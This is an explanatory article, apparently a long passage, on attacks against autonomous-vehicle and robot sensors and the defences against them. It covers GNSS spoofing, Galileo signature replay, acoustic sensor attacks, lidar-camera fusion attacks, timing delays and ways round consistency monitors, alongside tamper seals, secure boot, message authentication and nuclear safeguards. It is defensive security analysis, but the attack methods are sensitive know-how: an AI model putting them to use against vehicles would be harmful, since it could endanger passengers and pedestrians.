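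The problem has spread beyond the war zones where it first became common. According to Aviation Week, spoofing was reported in India throughout 2024 and 2025, and near Venezuela in late 2025. In early 2025, the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, issued a bulletin about interference in the North Atlantic. Aircraft usually encounter it before they reach the ocean, but some can't restore their navigation systems in flight and are still affected during the crossing.

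The total number of spoofing incidents is uncertain. Honeywell's Simon Innocent told Aviation Week that EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, had reported 6,000 in 2024, a quarter of them during approach. He said the true number was believed to be 50 times higher, which would be 300,000, but the article doesn't explain where the multiplier came from.

EASA's safety bulletin *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (updated July 2026) describes how interference affects aircraft. A false position can trigger a "pull up" warning from the system that protects against flying into terrain, even during cruise. Some crews responded by climbing steeply without coordinating with air traffic control. Interference can also cause uncommanded turns and errors in clocks, wind speeds and fuel calculations. Some of these problems last for the rest of the flight. Many systems on board use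 the same GNSS data, so a forged signal can cause several of them to fail together (a common-cause failure).

Pilots usually notice jamming quickly because the satellite position disappears. Spoofing can leave a believable position on the display, and aircraft have no specific alert to tell the crew which is happening. EASA considers spoofing the greater safety risk for this reason. Its advice to crews includes comparing GNSS time with another clock and checking their position with equipment that doesn't use GNSS. The advice is voluntary because EASA doesn't currently consider the problem an unsafe condition that would justify a mandatory directive.

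### Finding interference from aircraft broadcasts

EASA can use data broadcast by aircraft as well as pilots' reports. Most airliners regularly broadcast their position, along with a number from 0 to 11 that indicates how much the position can be trusted. A value of 11 means the aircraft is within 7.5 m of the reported position, and 0 means the uncertainty exceeds 20 nautical miles (37 km).

EASA treats 7 as the boundary between good and bad and calculates the share of aircraft in each region that broadcast a bad value. To rule out faulty equipment, it requires several affected aircraft in the same area, each with a long enough period of good signals earlier in the flight. It then averages the daily results over 7 and 30 days. Its list for November 25, 2026 has 43 affected regions for the previous week and 49 for the previous month, with Ankara at the top of both.

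The trust value that an aircraft broadcasts is better for detecting jamming than spoofing. It comes from the aircraft's own equipment, so a receiver that accepts a consistent set of forged signals may broadcast a false position with a good value. EASA therefore also looks for impossible speeds. If an aircraft broadcasts two positions 50 km apart within ten seconds, it would have had to fly at 5 km per second, about 20 times the speed of an airliner. EASA marks six regions for spoofing on its weekly list and ten on its monthly list. A forged position that drifted away at a normal flying speed would pass the speed test, so the lists may leave out some spoofing.

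Broadcasts are nevertheless a better measure of jamming than incident reports. EASA's guidance now lets airlines leave out jamming that had no effect on safety, because those reports had become a burden and added little. EASA still asks them to report every spoofing event. A fall in jamming reports could therefore mean only that airlines are reporting a smaller share of incidents.

### What Galileo's signature proves

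Since July 24, 2025, Europe's Galileo satellites have included a digital signature in their free public signal through a service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). Many existing receivers need only a software update to use it, according to ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing*. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) reports that manufacturers were building it into commercial products by July 2026.

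Each satellite's message contains its orbit and clock data, and the signature shows that the message comes from Galileo and hasn't been changed. But the signature doesn't authenticate the signal's travel time, which gives the pseudorange. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) lists "data" as authenticated and "ranging" as not.

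An attacker can record genuine satellite navigation signals and rebroadcast them slightly later. The signature is still valid, but each microsecond of delay adds about 300 m to the pseudorange, the receiver's measured distance to the satellite. If the delay is the same for all satellites, the receiver calculates the position of the antenna that recorded the signals and sets its own clock slightly late. Delays that differ between satellites can make it calculate some other position.

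EUSPA, the EU's space programme agency, says in *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* that the service makes signals unpredictable and difficult to replay. The signature contains data that nobody can know in advance, so an attacker can't generate the whole message ahead of time. A replayed signal also arrives late, which a receiver with a very good independent clock could detect. But an ordinary quartz clock with an error of one part in a million is off by a microsecond after one second, so it can't reveal a delay that small for long.

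The check is also delayed. The satellite sends a short authentication code with its data and, about half a minute later, publishes the key needed to check the code. In that time, the shuttle travels 450 m at 15 m/s. The delay is deliberate, because an attacker who had the key earlier could produce valid codes. The receiver also needs a roughly correct time from another source, or it might accept a message that an attacker forged after the key became public.

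According to the European Union's document, the service alone doesn't guarantee an authentic position, because this also depends on how the manufacturer builds the receiver. The document restricts the service to uses that don't affect human safety, unless certified or otherwise approved systems complement it. A driverless shuttle could still use the signature as one of several checks. But the signature covers only Galileo's data, so a receiver that also uses GPS could still accept a forged GPS message. The signature also can't restore a jammed signal.

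Two planned Galileo services will authenticate the ranging signals as well as the data, one of them on the next generation of satellites. The document doesn't list either service as real-time. Galileo's encrypted government service already authenticates ranging signals and data in real time, but it isn't open to the public.

### Sound and inertial sensors

Inertial sensors need no outside signal, but sound can still disturb them. Many contain a tiny mass on a spring, and sound at the right pitch makes the mass vibrate as if the machine were moving.

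In 2015, Yunmok Son and colleagues tested 15 models of gyroscope, a sensor that measures rotation, and found that sound affected seven of them. A drone with one of the vulnerable models lost control and crashed in all 20 trials. The speaker was attached to the drone, so the trials don't show how far away an attacker could be.

In 2017, Timothy Trippel and colleagues tested how sound affects 20 models of accelerometer, a sensor that measures acceleration. Sound distorted the readings of 75% of the models, and the team could control the output of 65%, at least briefly. This control is possible because the sensor takes readings at regular intervals, so a fast vibration can look like a slow or constant acceleration, just as a spinning wheel can appear to stand still in a film.

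Soundproof housing reduces the vibration. Trippel and colleagues also proposed taking readings at slightly random moments, so that a steady vibration looks like noise and mostly averages out. This is similar to the random timing in newer lidars and has a similar limit. The attacker has a harder time choosing a false value, but can still make the sensor's readings useless with a loud enough sound.

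## Does combining different kinds of sensor stop an attacker?

A laser aimed at a lidar doesn't change what a camera records, so an attacker who wants to fake a pedestrian may have to produce matching false readings in both sensors at the same time. Whether this is necessary depends on how the software combines the readings, because some methods let a false reading from one sensor determine the result.

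### Early and late fusion

Late fusion runs detection software on each sensor separately and then combines the detections. Khan and colleagues describe a common way to check whether a camera and a lidar have detected the same object. The software projects the lidar's three-dimensional box onto the camera image, where it can compare the lidar's box $L$ with the camera's box $C$. The two match if

$$\frac{\text{area}(L \cap C)}{\text{area}(L \cup C)} > \tau.$$

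The top of the fraction is the area that both boxes cover, the bottom is the area that at least one covers, and $\tau$ is a threshold the designer sets. Suppose both boxes are 100 pixels wide and equally tall, and the threshold is 0.5. If one box is shifted 20 pixels sideways from the other, the ratio is 80/120, or 0.67, so they match. At 40 pixels, the ratio is 60/140, or 0.43, so the software treats them as two objects.

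Suppose the lidar detects a pedestrian 30 m ahead of the shuttle and the camera detects nothing. The designer has to decide in advance what the shuttle does.

| Rule | Attacker fakes an object in one sensor | Attacker hides an object from one sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must detect it | Shuttle ignores the fake | Shuttle misses the real object |
| One sensor is enough | Shuttle brakes for the fake | Shuttle still detects the real object |

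Neither rule blocks both attacks. The second rule misses fewer pedestrians through ordinary sensor error. If each sensor independently misses 5% of pedestrians, the first rule, which requires both sensors to detect a pedestrian, misses 9.75% of them, while the second, which requires only one, misses 0.25%. But the second rule also makes the shuttle easier to stop with a fake.

Early fusion combines the sensor data before detecting any objects. The software uses the measured positions and angles of the camera and lidar to match each lidar point to a camera pixel. It adds visual information from that pixel to the point, and a single neural network detects objects in the combined data. This takes more computation and requires precise calibration, but the network can combine weak evidence, such as a dozen lidar points and a blurred outline.

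With early fusion, there may be no separate camera detection that could contradict the lidar. The network settles any conflict according to what it learned in training. As a rough illustration, suppose it scores the evidence for a pedestrian as

$$0.9 \times \text{lidar} + 0.1 \times \text{camera}$$

and reports one above 0.5. Lidar evidence of 0.8 with no camera evidence gives 0.72, so the lidar alone is enough. Camera evidence of 1 with no lidar evidence gives 0.1. The car has two kinds of sensor, but an attacker needs only the lidar. Real networks are far more complicated, so engineers have to measure how much each sensor counts.

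### Adding more lidars

Extra sensors of the same kind can also help, as Lee, Flinchbaugh and colleagues at Southern Methodist University found in *Effects of Redundant LiDAR Sensors on Object Hiding Attacks* (2025). They put one, two or three lidars on the roof of a simulated car running Autoware, then altered the data from the central lidar to hide other vehicles. One attack moved up to 400 of the points on a vehicle by one to three metres. The other deleted all points in a sector up to 40 degrees wide. Autoware merges the points from all the lidars before it looks for objects, so the untouched lidars can supply the missing points.

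The table shows how much less often the strongest version of each attack succeeded than it did against a single lidar.

| Attack | Two lidars | Three lidars |
|---|---|---|
| Moved points | 75% less often | 83% less often |
| Deleted sector | 65% less often | 83% less often |

The size of the benefit is less certain than these figures suggest. When the attack moved points, the software detected about 30% of vehicles when it used one lidar and more than 99% when it used two or three. By the paper's definitions, a detection rate above 99% means that almost no attacks succeeded, so successful attacks should have fallen by more than 83%. Perhaps the team counted detections differently for the two measures.

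The benefit also depends on the attacker reaching only one lidar. In the two-lidar car, the sensors were 7 cm apart, and a real laser beam might well hit both. The need for precise timing wouldn't necessarily protect the second lidar either, because the flood attacks described in the previous section work without it. Lee and colleagues conclude that an attacker would need to target every lidar that can see the object.

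The simulated lidars shared more than 99% of their field of view. On many real cars, some lidars cover only the front, rear or sides, and an object that only one lidar can detect gets no extra protection. The results for pedestrians are weak evidence, because with a single lidar the software recognised fewer than 5% of pedestrians even without an attack.

The study covered only hidden objects. Merging the points wouldn't remove a fake object, because the forged points would stay in the merged data. To reject them, the software would have to compare the data from each lidar and find that only one detected the object.

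### Earlier attacks on combined sensors

The best-known attacks on sensor fusion date from 2020 to 2023. They help explain how fusion fails, but their success rates were measured on the software of that time.

In 2020, Junjie Shen and colleagues presented FusionRipper, an attack on a car's estimated position. It exploits the way fusion software adjusts its weights. When lidar matching is uncertain, the software gives GNSS more influence, and a forged GNSS position can then pull the estimate much further. In the shuttle's earlier example, GNSS had a weight of 0.2, and a 3 m shift produced a lasting error of about 0.86 m. With weights of 0.5 for GNSS, 0.45 for dead reckoning and 0.05 for lidar matching, the same shift produces an error of

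$$\frac{0.5 \times 3}{1 - 0.45} \approx 2.7\text{ m}.$$

Shen and colleagues simulated an attack by adding forged positions to sensor data recorded on six real drives. The attack shifted the car's position estimate far enough that it would have sent the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts, and into the oncoming lane in at least 91%. They assumed the attacker could follow the car and keep forging its GNSS signal.

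A single object can also deceive two kinds of sensor. In 2021, Yulong Cao and colleagues changed the shape of objects such as traffic cones until software that combines lidar and camera data failed to recognise them. The shape affects both the lidar points and the camera image, so it is a common cause of failure. The attack worked more than 90% of the time, and a 3D-printed version also worked in front of a real lidar and camera. The attackers needed detailed knowledge of the software. Adding radar doesn't fully solve the problem. Khan and colleagues cite a 2024 attack by Zhu and colleagues that used objects to deceive camera, lidar and radar together.

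Spencer Hallyburton and colleagues published the frustum attack in 2022. It targets camera-lidar fusion but needs only forged lidar points. The team first found that earlier lidar attacks could not disrupt this fusion, which is good evidence that a second kind of sensor helps. They then looked for forged points that the camera would not contradict. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion in Autonomy* (Hallyburton, 2025) describes the resulting attack as keeping the two sensors' interpretations consistent.

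The attack works because a single camera measures direction much better than distance. Suppose the camera correctly detects a car 20 m ahead. If forged lidar points show a car of the same size directly behind it at 28 m, the forged car's box, projected into the camera image, is about 0.71 times as wide and as tall as the camera's box. It covers half the area, so the two still just match at an overlap threshold of 0.5. A forged car as close as about 14 m would also match. The real car's lidar points are still there, so a rule that allows only one lidar object per camera box might expose the conflict or might pick the wrong object. All eight detection algorithms the team tested were vulnerable.

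Two cameras a known distance apart can measure depth by comparing their images. In Duke University's *WARNING*, an article about this research, the engineer Miroslav Pajic recommends them as a check on lidar, but notes that no software for deciding whether the cameras and lidar agree had been sufficiently validated. The check also becomes less accurate with distance. With cameras 30 cm apart, a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a matching error of half a pixel, the depth error is about 0.7 m at 20 m but 6 m at 60 m.

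In *Fusion Is Not Enough*, first released in 2023, Zhiyuan Cheng and colleagues attacked only the camera in detectors that combined camera and lidar data. Their optimised patterns reduced average precision (a score from 0 to 1 for how well a detector finds objects) from 0.824 to 0.353, even though the lidar data remained correct. The network had learned to rely partly on the camera, so a bad image could spoil a detection that the lidar alone might have supported.

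### When one sensor's data arrives late

An attacker can also disrupt fusion by delaying sensor data without altering it. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues tested this attack, called DejaVu, in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025). The attacker needs access to the vehicle's internal network to put new timestamps on old sensor data. The fusion software then combines a current camera image with an old lidar scan as if they showed the same moment.

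The team tested MVXNet, an early-fusion detector, on KITTI, a widely used set of recorded drives. They measured the detector's performance as mean average precision, here on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Delay | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 87.6 | 73.2 |
| Camera, five frames | 84.0 | 87.6 | 73.2 |
| Lidar, one frame | 9.7 | 34.2 | 32.9 |

The detector clearly relies more on the lidar than on the camera. In one example, it reported a pedestrian who was in the old lidar scan but no longer in the current image.

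Despite the fall from 84.1 to 9.7, the detector may still have recognised most cars but put them in the wrong place. One frame is about 0.1 seconds, in which the shuttle travels 1.5 m, so a parked car 4 m long would appear 1.5 m from its correct position. The overlap ratio would be 2.5/5.5, or 0.45. KITTI's usual rule for cars requires 0.7, so the test would count the car as missed. An error of 1.5 m can be dangerous, but it is a different failure from not detecting the car.

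A second detector, BEVFusion, also relied mainly on lidar. On another set of recorded drives, its score for cars fell from 88.8 to 82.2 when the camera was one frame late, to 30.5 when the lidar was, and to 9.6 when both were. Longer delays should put moving objects further from their correct positions, but they made almost no further difference, so these figures deserve some caution.

For tracking, which follows each object from frame to frame, the camera mattered more. A three-frame camera delay cut the tested system's accuracy score from 82.1 to 22.1, while a five-frame lidar delay cut it only to 80.5. An engineer therefore can't protect only the sensor that matters most for detection. Even for detection, an attacker may do a lot of harm by designing the input to a sensor whose delays hardly matter, as the camera-only patterns showed.

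Shahriar and colleagues also attacked a simulated car running Autoware. The car had three lidars, but the redundancy didn't help because the attacker could impersonate all of them on the shared network. In one run, the car collided head-on with a truck it had failed to detect. In another, it braked hard for a vehicle that had already passed. These runs were demonstrations, and no success rate was given. The team also tested the attack on three small networked computers that exchanged recorded data at one frame per second, but never on a physical vehicle, where varying network delays could make the timing harder to control.

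### The Cross-Modal Phantom study

Attackers who target one sensor look for a false reading that the other sensor won't contradict. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) proposes creating the same false object in both the camera and the lidar. In the paper's scenario, an attacker near the road projects an infrared pattern that registers on the camera as a pedestrian or car, and injects matching points into the lidar.

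The test used 400 recorded KITTI scenes, with a false car added to 200 of them and a false pedestrian to the other 200, at distances of 20 to 40 m. The software detected 176 of the cars and 166 of the pedestrians, so the attack succeeded in 85.5% of scenes. The software's average confidence was 0.75 for the detected cars and 0.56 for the detected pedestrians, just above the 0.5 required to count as a success.

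The researchers inserted the false objects directly into the image files and lidar data, using cars and pedestrians from other KITTI scenes. A detector should recognise most cars and pedestrians that look like the ones in its training data. The 85.5% therefore shows what might happen after an attacker has produced nearly perfect signals, not how often an attacker could produce them.

It is also unclear whether the camera made any difference. Khan and Hasan call their system an early-fusion pipeline, but its detector, PointPillars, normally uses only lidar points, and the review by Khan and colleagues lists it as a lidar algorithm. If the detector didn't use the image, the test was only a lidar attack. Running each scene with only the lidar altered, and comparing the success rate with the original 85.5%, would help to show how much the matching camera image added. The study doesn't include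 this test, so it doesn't establish that consistency between the sensors deceived the software.

Producing both signals on a road would be much harder. The attacker needs a clear line to both sensors, has to estimate their relative positions, and must align the signals within tens of milliseconds. With late fusion and a threshold of 0.5, the two boxes can differ sideways by at most a third of their width. For a pedestrian half a metre wide, the limit is 17 cm, and the attacker has to stay within it as the car approaches. Car cameras usually have filters that block much infrared light, and sunlight weakens the projected pattern. Khan and Hasan acknowledge that they simulated the results of the attack and leave the physical equipment to future work.

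### How much of the evidence comes from real roads

Of the 48 peer-reviewed papers that Khan and colleagues examined, only seven studied attacks on sensor fusion. Some of those seven altered just one sensor, which leaves very little work on coordinated attacks. Only 15 of the 48 include real-world tests, and fewer still cover a range of weather and lighting. Those 15 include attacks on single sensors, such as stickers on road signs. Even if all seven fusion papers had included a physical test, the evidence would be thin.

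Khan and Hasan co-wrote this review, which uses the shortage of fusion research to introduce an early version of their own attack, so they have a reason to stress the shortage. But their explanation for it is plausible. A physical test needs a closed track, safety drivers and equipment that can target several sensors at once, and car companies rarely let academics examine their fusion software.

Researchers therefore tend to use open-source software and a few public data sets. One of these, KITTI, contains recordings from one German city and its surroundings, and the tests described here used one forward camera and one lidar. Such tests can reveal a weakness in a fusion method, but they don't show how often an attack would work on a robotaxi with many more sensors. A commercial system may have better checks or undiscovered weaknesses.

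Pajic told Duke University that there is little risk of someone setting up lasers to trick individual cars on a highway. He sees much more risk in military settings, where one vehicle can be a valuable target. He also worries about attackers finding a way to insert false data without a laser, because they could then reach many vehicles at once. An attack through the vehicle's network, such as DejaVu, is closer to this laser-free kind.

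### Checking whether the sensors agree

Fusion software tries to produce the best estimate from its inputs, so it may hide a disagreement that a separate monitor could report. Quinonez, Safaoui and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Reality*, built such a monitor for vehicles that follow each other closely in a platoon. A camera and a lidar on the following vehicle both measure the distance to the vehicle ahead and its sideways position. For distance, the monitor calculates

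$$\Delta = d_{\text{lidar}} - d_{\text{camera}}$$

and feeds the size of the difference into the cumulative-sum test described earlier, which subtracts a constant $b$ at every reading.

Suppose an attacker makes the camera's distance drift by 1 cm per reading, at ten readings a second. If $b = 0.2$ m, the alarm limit is 2 m and there is no noise, the sum starts to climb after two seconds and passes the limit after four, when the error is 40 cm. A monitor that checks only the camera against its own predictions might miss such a slow drift.

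Comparing the two sensors' distance readings doesn't by itself show which sensor is wrong. Quinonez and colleagues therefore also run SAVIOR, their earlier physics-based monitor, on each sensor, so that the vehicle can ignore a compromised sensor and rely on the other. This works against abrupt attacks, but if an attacker shifts a reading slowly enough to get past SAVIOR, the vehicle has two conflicting distances and no way to choose between them. It can still increase its distance from the vehicle ahead.

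The design assumes that the attacker controls only one of the two sensors. An attacker who controls both can make the two distances drift in the same direction by 1 cm per reading. $\Delta$ then stays at zero and the monitor raises no alarm, although both distances are 3 m wrong after half a minute. The attacker doesn't need to match them exactly, because any difference below 20 cm adds nothing to the sum. Detecting this attack requires a third source that the attacker can't reach, such as a radar.

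Making false data consistent across two sensors is still harder than falsifying one sensor's data. For example, an attacker who has planted malicious code in a lidar may not have access to the camera's data. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) applies this restriction to its attacks on simulated and recorded driving.

Stereo cameras would make the coordinated phantom harder to produce. If an attacker projects a picture of a pedestrian onto the road and forges lidar points to match, the cameras measure a flat image on the road surface while the lidar data show an upright person. At short range, the difference should be obvious. Stereo cameras don't help when the attacker uses a solid object, because the object's measured shape and distance are correct and the software misclassifies it. A simpler check that stops the car for any solid obstacle in its path, whatever its label, would be more useful.

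Timing attacks can get past checks that compare objects and positions. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) detects forged readings by checking whether they are consistent in space and over time. Shahriar and colleagues argue, but did not test, that PhyScout would miss a small delay within the fusion software's normal tolerance, because the delay creates no obvious conflict. They propose comparing the motion in the sensor data with readings from the wheels and inertial sensors, and checking that every message is new.

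Sensors that are all late by the same amount still agree with each other, as they do when they share a faulty clock. In the tracking test, delaying both camera and lidar by five frames only lowered the accuracy score from 82.1 to 80.9, but the shuttle would have travelled 7.5 m in that half second. The monitor needs a trusted clock to detect the delay, because comparing the delayed sensors with each other would show nothing wrong.

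Nearby vehicles can give a car a view that doesn't depend on its own sensors or network. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, compare a car's lidar scan with its neighbours' scans to find fake and hidden objects, then steer the car around the estimated positions of the real objects. They assume that an attacker can usually forge the lidar signals of only one vehicle at a time. That assumption is reasonable for a laser aimed at a moving car, but a neighbour could also send false data deliberately.

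Hallyburton addresses that case by giving each vehicle a trust score, based on its behaviour and what the other vehicles observe, and giving less weight to data from vehicles with low scores. In a simulated city, this greatly reduced the effect of fake, hidden and displaced objects. Several vehicles that send the same false data are harder to deal with. If two of them report the same nonexistent pedestrian and only one other car can see that part of the road, that car's correct report looks wrong.

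## How are sensor hardware and data links protected against tampering?

An attacker who can open a sensor's housing or send messages on the shuttle's internal network may be able to defeat the comparisons between sensors described so far. A reading passes from the sensor's housing through its processor and the network to the controller, and each stage needs its own protection.

### The housing

A tamper-evident seal is a strip, wire loop or coating that nobody can remove and replace without leaving marks. A seal over the mounting screws of the shuttle's lidar would show that someone had loosened them, but only if someone inspects it. If technicians inspect the seals every Monday and someone turns the lidar by a degree that night, the shuttle could use misaligned readings for a week.

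Seals also have to be inspected well. Roger Johnston and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory examined more than 200 types of seal and reported that they could defeat all of them quickly with simple methods. Johnston argued that many seals would work much better if inspectors knew which signs of tampering to look for.

A tamper-responsive enclosure responds to tampering without waiting for an inspector to find it. In a typical design, a fine wire mesh surrounds the electronics. If someone drills through the mesh, a battery-powered circuit erases the secret keys that the sensor uses to authenticate its messages. The controller then stops accepting the sensor's readings, even though the sensor may still measure correctly.

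Tampering with the enclosure therefore causes an obvious loss of data rather than a possible forgery. But vibration or a failing battery can also trigger the tamper response and disable a healthy sensor, and an attacker who only wants to disable the sensor can trigger it deliberately. The mesh can't cover the lidar's window, so someone can still block the view without touching the electronics.

### Secure start-up

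An intact housing is little help if the sensor runs altered software. Secure start-up checks the software in stages:

1. The processor starts with a small program that the manufacturer has fixed permanently in the chip.
2. This program checks the manufacturer's digital signature on the next program and runs it only if the signature is valid.
3. Each program checks the next in the same way, until the measuring software is running.

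The manufacturer signs the software with a private key, and the chip holds a matching public key that can check signatures but not create them. An attacker who changes the software can't produce a valid signature for it without the private key.

An old version of the software still has a valid signature, however, even if it contains a flaw that the manufacturer has since fixed. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the main international regulation on vehicle cybersecurity, lists downgrading to such a version among the threats that carmakers must consider. The usual defence is a minimum version number, stored in the chip, that can only go up.

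Secure start-up also doesn't stop an attacker from exploiting a flaw in genuine software after it has started.

### Checking one message

Once the sensor is running, it has to send its readings over a network that other devices may share. Suppose the shuttle's wheel encoder and controller share a secret key $K$. For each reading $y$, the encoder calculates a short tag from the key, its own identity and a message counter $n$ that goes up by one each time:

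$$T = \mathrm{MAC}_K(\text{identity},\, n,\, y).$$

MAC stands for message authentication code. Without $K$, an attacker can't calculate the right tag for a new message. (A digital signature, as in secure start-up, can do the same job but takes more computing.)

The encoder sends "encoder 2, message 4,172, 15.0 m/s" together with its tag. The controller recalculates the tag from the message and its own copy of the key, and checks that it matches the one it received. It also checks that the message counter is higher than the last one it accepted, 4,171. Both checks pass, so the controller uses the reading and stores 4,172 as the last accepted counter. The table shows what happens to this message and to several others that could arrive next.

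| Message | Tag | Counter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine message 4,172 | Correct | New | Accepted |
| Message 4,173, with the speed changed to 5.0 m/s | Wrong | New | Rejected |
| Message 3,900, recorded at a stop and replayed | Correct | Old | Rejected |
| Message 3,900, renumbered as 4,173 | Wrong | New | Rejected |
| Genuine message 4,173, held back for two seconds | Correct | New | Accepted |

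The delayed message passes because nobody has changed or repeated it, but the shuttle has travelled 30 m in the meantime. The controller therefore also needs a timing check like the one in a runtime monitor, and the tag should cover the timestamp so that an attacker can't change it.

Protection against replayed messages must also survive a restart. If a power cut resets the controller's minimum accepted counter value to zero, the controller will accept every recorded message again. To prevent this, designers can store the counter in permanent memory or have the devices agree on a new key at each start.

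Older networks leave little room for tags, since a message on a classic CAN bus carries only eight bytes of data. One profile in AUTOSAR, the car industry's shared software standard, uses a 24-bit tag and sends only the last eight bits of the counter, which leaves four bytes for the reading. A random guess at the tag has a 1 in 16.8 million chance of being right, so an attacker trying 1,000 a second would need almost five hours on average. That delay gives enough protection only if the controller reacts to failed tags. At that rate, an alarm triggered by ten failures would sound within a hundredth of a second.

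### What a valid signature proves

Suppose the shuttle's front camera has an intact seal, started securely, and signs every image. Someone hangs a large printed photograph of an empty road in front of it. The camera's image of the photograph has a valid signature and a correct counter, even though the photograph may be hiding a pedestrian.

The signature proves that the image came from a device holding the camera's key and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the scene was genuine. Signing also can't reveal a forged laser pulse or satellite signal that enters an intact sensor. If an attacker has copied the key, the signature doesn't prove which device sent the image.

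### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has worked on this problem for decades. Its inspectors verify that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. They have to allow for the possibility that the cheater is the site's operator, who controls the building, the lighting and the power supply, and is often there when the inspectors are not.

In a storeroom with 100 containers of nuclear material, for example, inspectors count the containers, measure the contents of some and compare the results with the operator's records. They then seal the containers and leave cameras running. One traditional metal seal has unique marks on the inside, which the inspectors' agency photographs before use and checks against the photographs when the seal comes back. An electronic seal sends light through a loop of optical fibre and records when anyone opens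 it.

The cameras sit in tamper-indicating housings with backup batteries, and modern ones sign each image inside the camera. An operator who swaps the stored images or cuts into the cable can't produce valid signatures for the false images. The operator could still put a photograph of the storeroom in front of the lens. But the camera might record someone placing the photograph, so the agency sets the interval between images shorter than the time needed to remove material. Even if the trick worked, the operator would also have to keep the container seals looking intact.

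When the inspectors return, they check the seals, review the images and measure a random sample of containers. If the operator has emptied $r$ of the $N$ containers and the inspectors measure $n$ of them, the probability that they find at least one empty container is

$$P = 1 - \binom{N-r}{n} \bigg/ \binom{N}{n}.$$

If ten of the 100 containers have been emptied and inspectors measure 20, they have about a 90% chance of measuring at least one of the emptied ones. If only one has been emptied, the chance is 20%, so inspectors depend much more on the seals and cameras to detect a small theft. The calculation assumes that the operator can't predict which containers the inspectors will choose.

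For material that is hard to remeasure, the agency can guard against tampering with diverse redundancy, using two devices, such as a seal and a camera, that can't fail or be defeated in the same way.

Safeguards can expose tampering but can't force an operator to keep the equipment running. In June 2022, Iran removed 27 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras. The removal was obvious, but it left inspectors with no further footage from those cameras. They could count the centrifuge parts that Iran showed them later, but they couldn't be sure how many it had made in the meantime.

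### Triton and the need for separation

Many industrial plants have a safety controller that is separate from the normal controls and shuts the plant down if, for example, the pressure gets too high. In 2017, attackers used malware now known as Triton to break into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia.

The security company FireEye, which investigated, reported that the attackers had gained remote access to the engineering computer used to program the safety controllers. The controllers, Schneider Electric's Triconex model, had a physical key switch that could block program changes, but someone had left it in the position that allowed them.

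Each controller had three processors that voted on every decision. Voting protects against a fault in one processor, but an attacker who can reprogram the controller can change all three. The redundancy still helped, because the controllers shut the plant down when a check found that the processors' program code didn't match, and the investigation of that shutdown uncovered the attack. Nobody was hurt, and FireEye thought the attackers had caused the shutdown by accident while developing a way to do physical damage.

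FireEye also found that the attackers had access to the plant's normal control system. They could have used it to create dangerous conditions after disabling the safety controllers. Stuxnet had taken over a system that protected centrifuges, but Triton was the first publicly known malware built to attack this type of safety controller.

A protective system's programming therefore has to be as separate as its sensors and its way of stopping the machine, so that nobody can change it from the network it protects against. On the shuttle, the protective system could be a small brake controller with a short-range radar. It could send its status to the driving computer through a one-way link and accept new software only when a technician turns a key. This makes updates less convenient, because a fleet of 1,000 shuttles would need 1,000 visits for each one.

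### A flaw that could spread between robots

In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree, including the Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and the G1 and H1 humanoids. The flaw was in the Bluetooth function that owners use to connect a robot to Wi-Fi. It let an attacker within radio range take full control of the robot's computer, and an infected robot could then automatically infect others nearby. Later that month, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes.

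An attacker who controls the robot's computer can use any keys stored on it, so the robot could send false readings with valid tags. Keys in a separate security chip would be harder to copy, but the attacker might still get the chip to sign false data. An attack that spreads between robots also creates a common-cause failure across a fleet. In a warehouse with ten robots, nine infected robots can't be used to check the tenth. An emergency stop that cuts power to the motors without going through the robot's computer would still work.

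### Joining the alarms

A live security monitor collects alarms of different kinds and looks for combinations that suggest an attack:

- Network alarms include an unknown device or a sudden rise in the number of messages.
- Device alarms include failed tags, unexpected restarts and software that fails its start-up check.
- Physical alarms include an open depot door or a broken enclosure mesh.

Sensor restarts happen about once a day on the shuttle. A lidar restart at 2:20 a.m. would look much more suspicious if the lidar's enclosure alarm had gone off six minutes earlier and no technician was scheduled.

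Combining alarms can also greatly reduce the number that staff have to investigate. If each shuttle has one restart a day and one false enclosure alarm every 100 days, a fleet of 1,000 has ten false enclosure alarms a day. If the two are unrelated, a restart and a false enclosure alarm will occur within ten minutes of each other on the same shuttle about once a week across the fleet. The real figure will be higher, because a deep pothole could cause both. A monitor that responded only to the combination would also miss an attacker who opened the enclosure without restarting the lidar, so a broken mesh still needs its own response.

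The monitor also misses other kinds of tampering. It raises no alarm when someone puts a photograph in front of the camera, because every device and message is genuine. It can't tell a dishonest technician with a valid work order from an honest one. If a sensor arrives from the factory with malicious software, the monitor may learn its behaviour as normal. An intruder may also delete the event logs, so each device should send copies to a computer it can't alter.

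A monitor with access to every device can give attackers a way into the system. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and partners in six other countries, recommends that plants push data out to AI systems instead of giving those systems permanent access to the control network. This limits what an attacker can do through the monitor, but it also means the monitor can't directly stop a machine.

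### What the law requires

UN Regulation 155 binds manufacturers seeking vehicle approval in countries that apply it, including the EU members, the UK and Japan but not the United States. A manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management, valid for up to three years. It must continually monitor its vehicles on the road, including by analysing their data and logs for attacks. Each vehicle type must have measures to detect and prevent attacks and must record enough data for investigators to analyse them. The manufacturer must report to the approval authority at least once a year, and the authority can withdraw the certificate if the reports or the response are inadequate.

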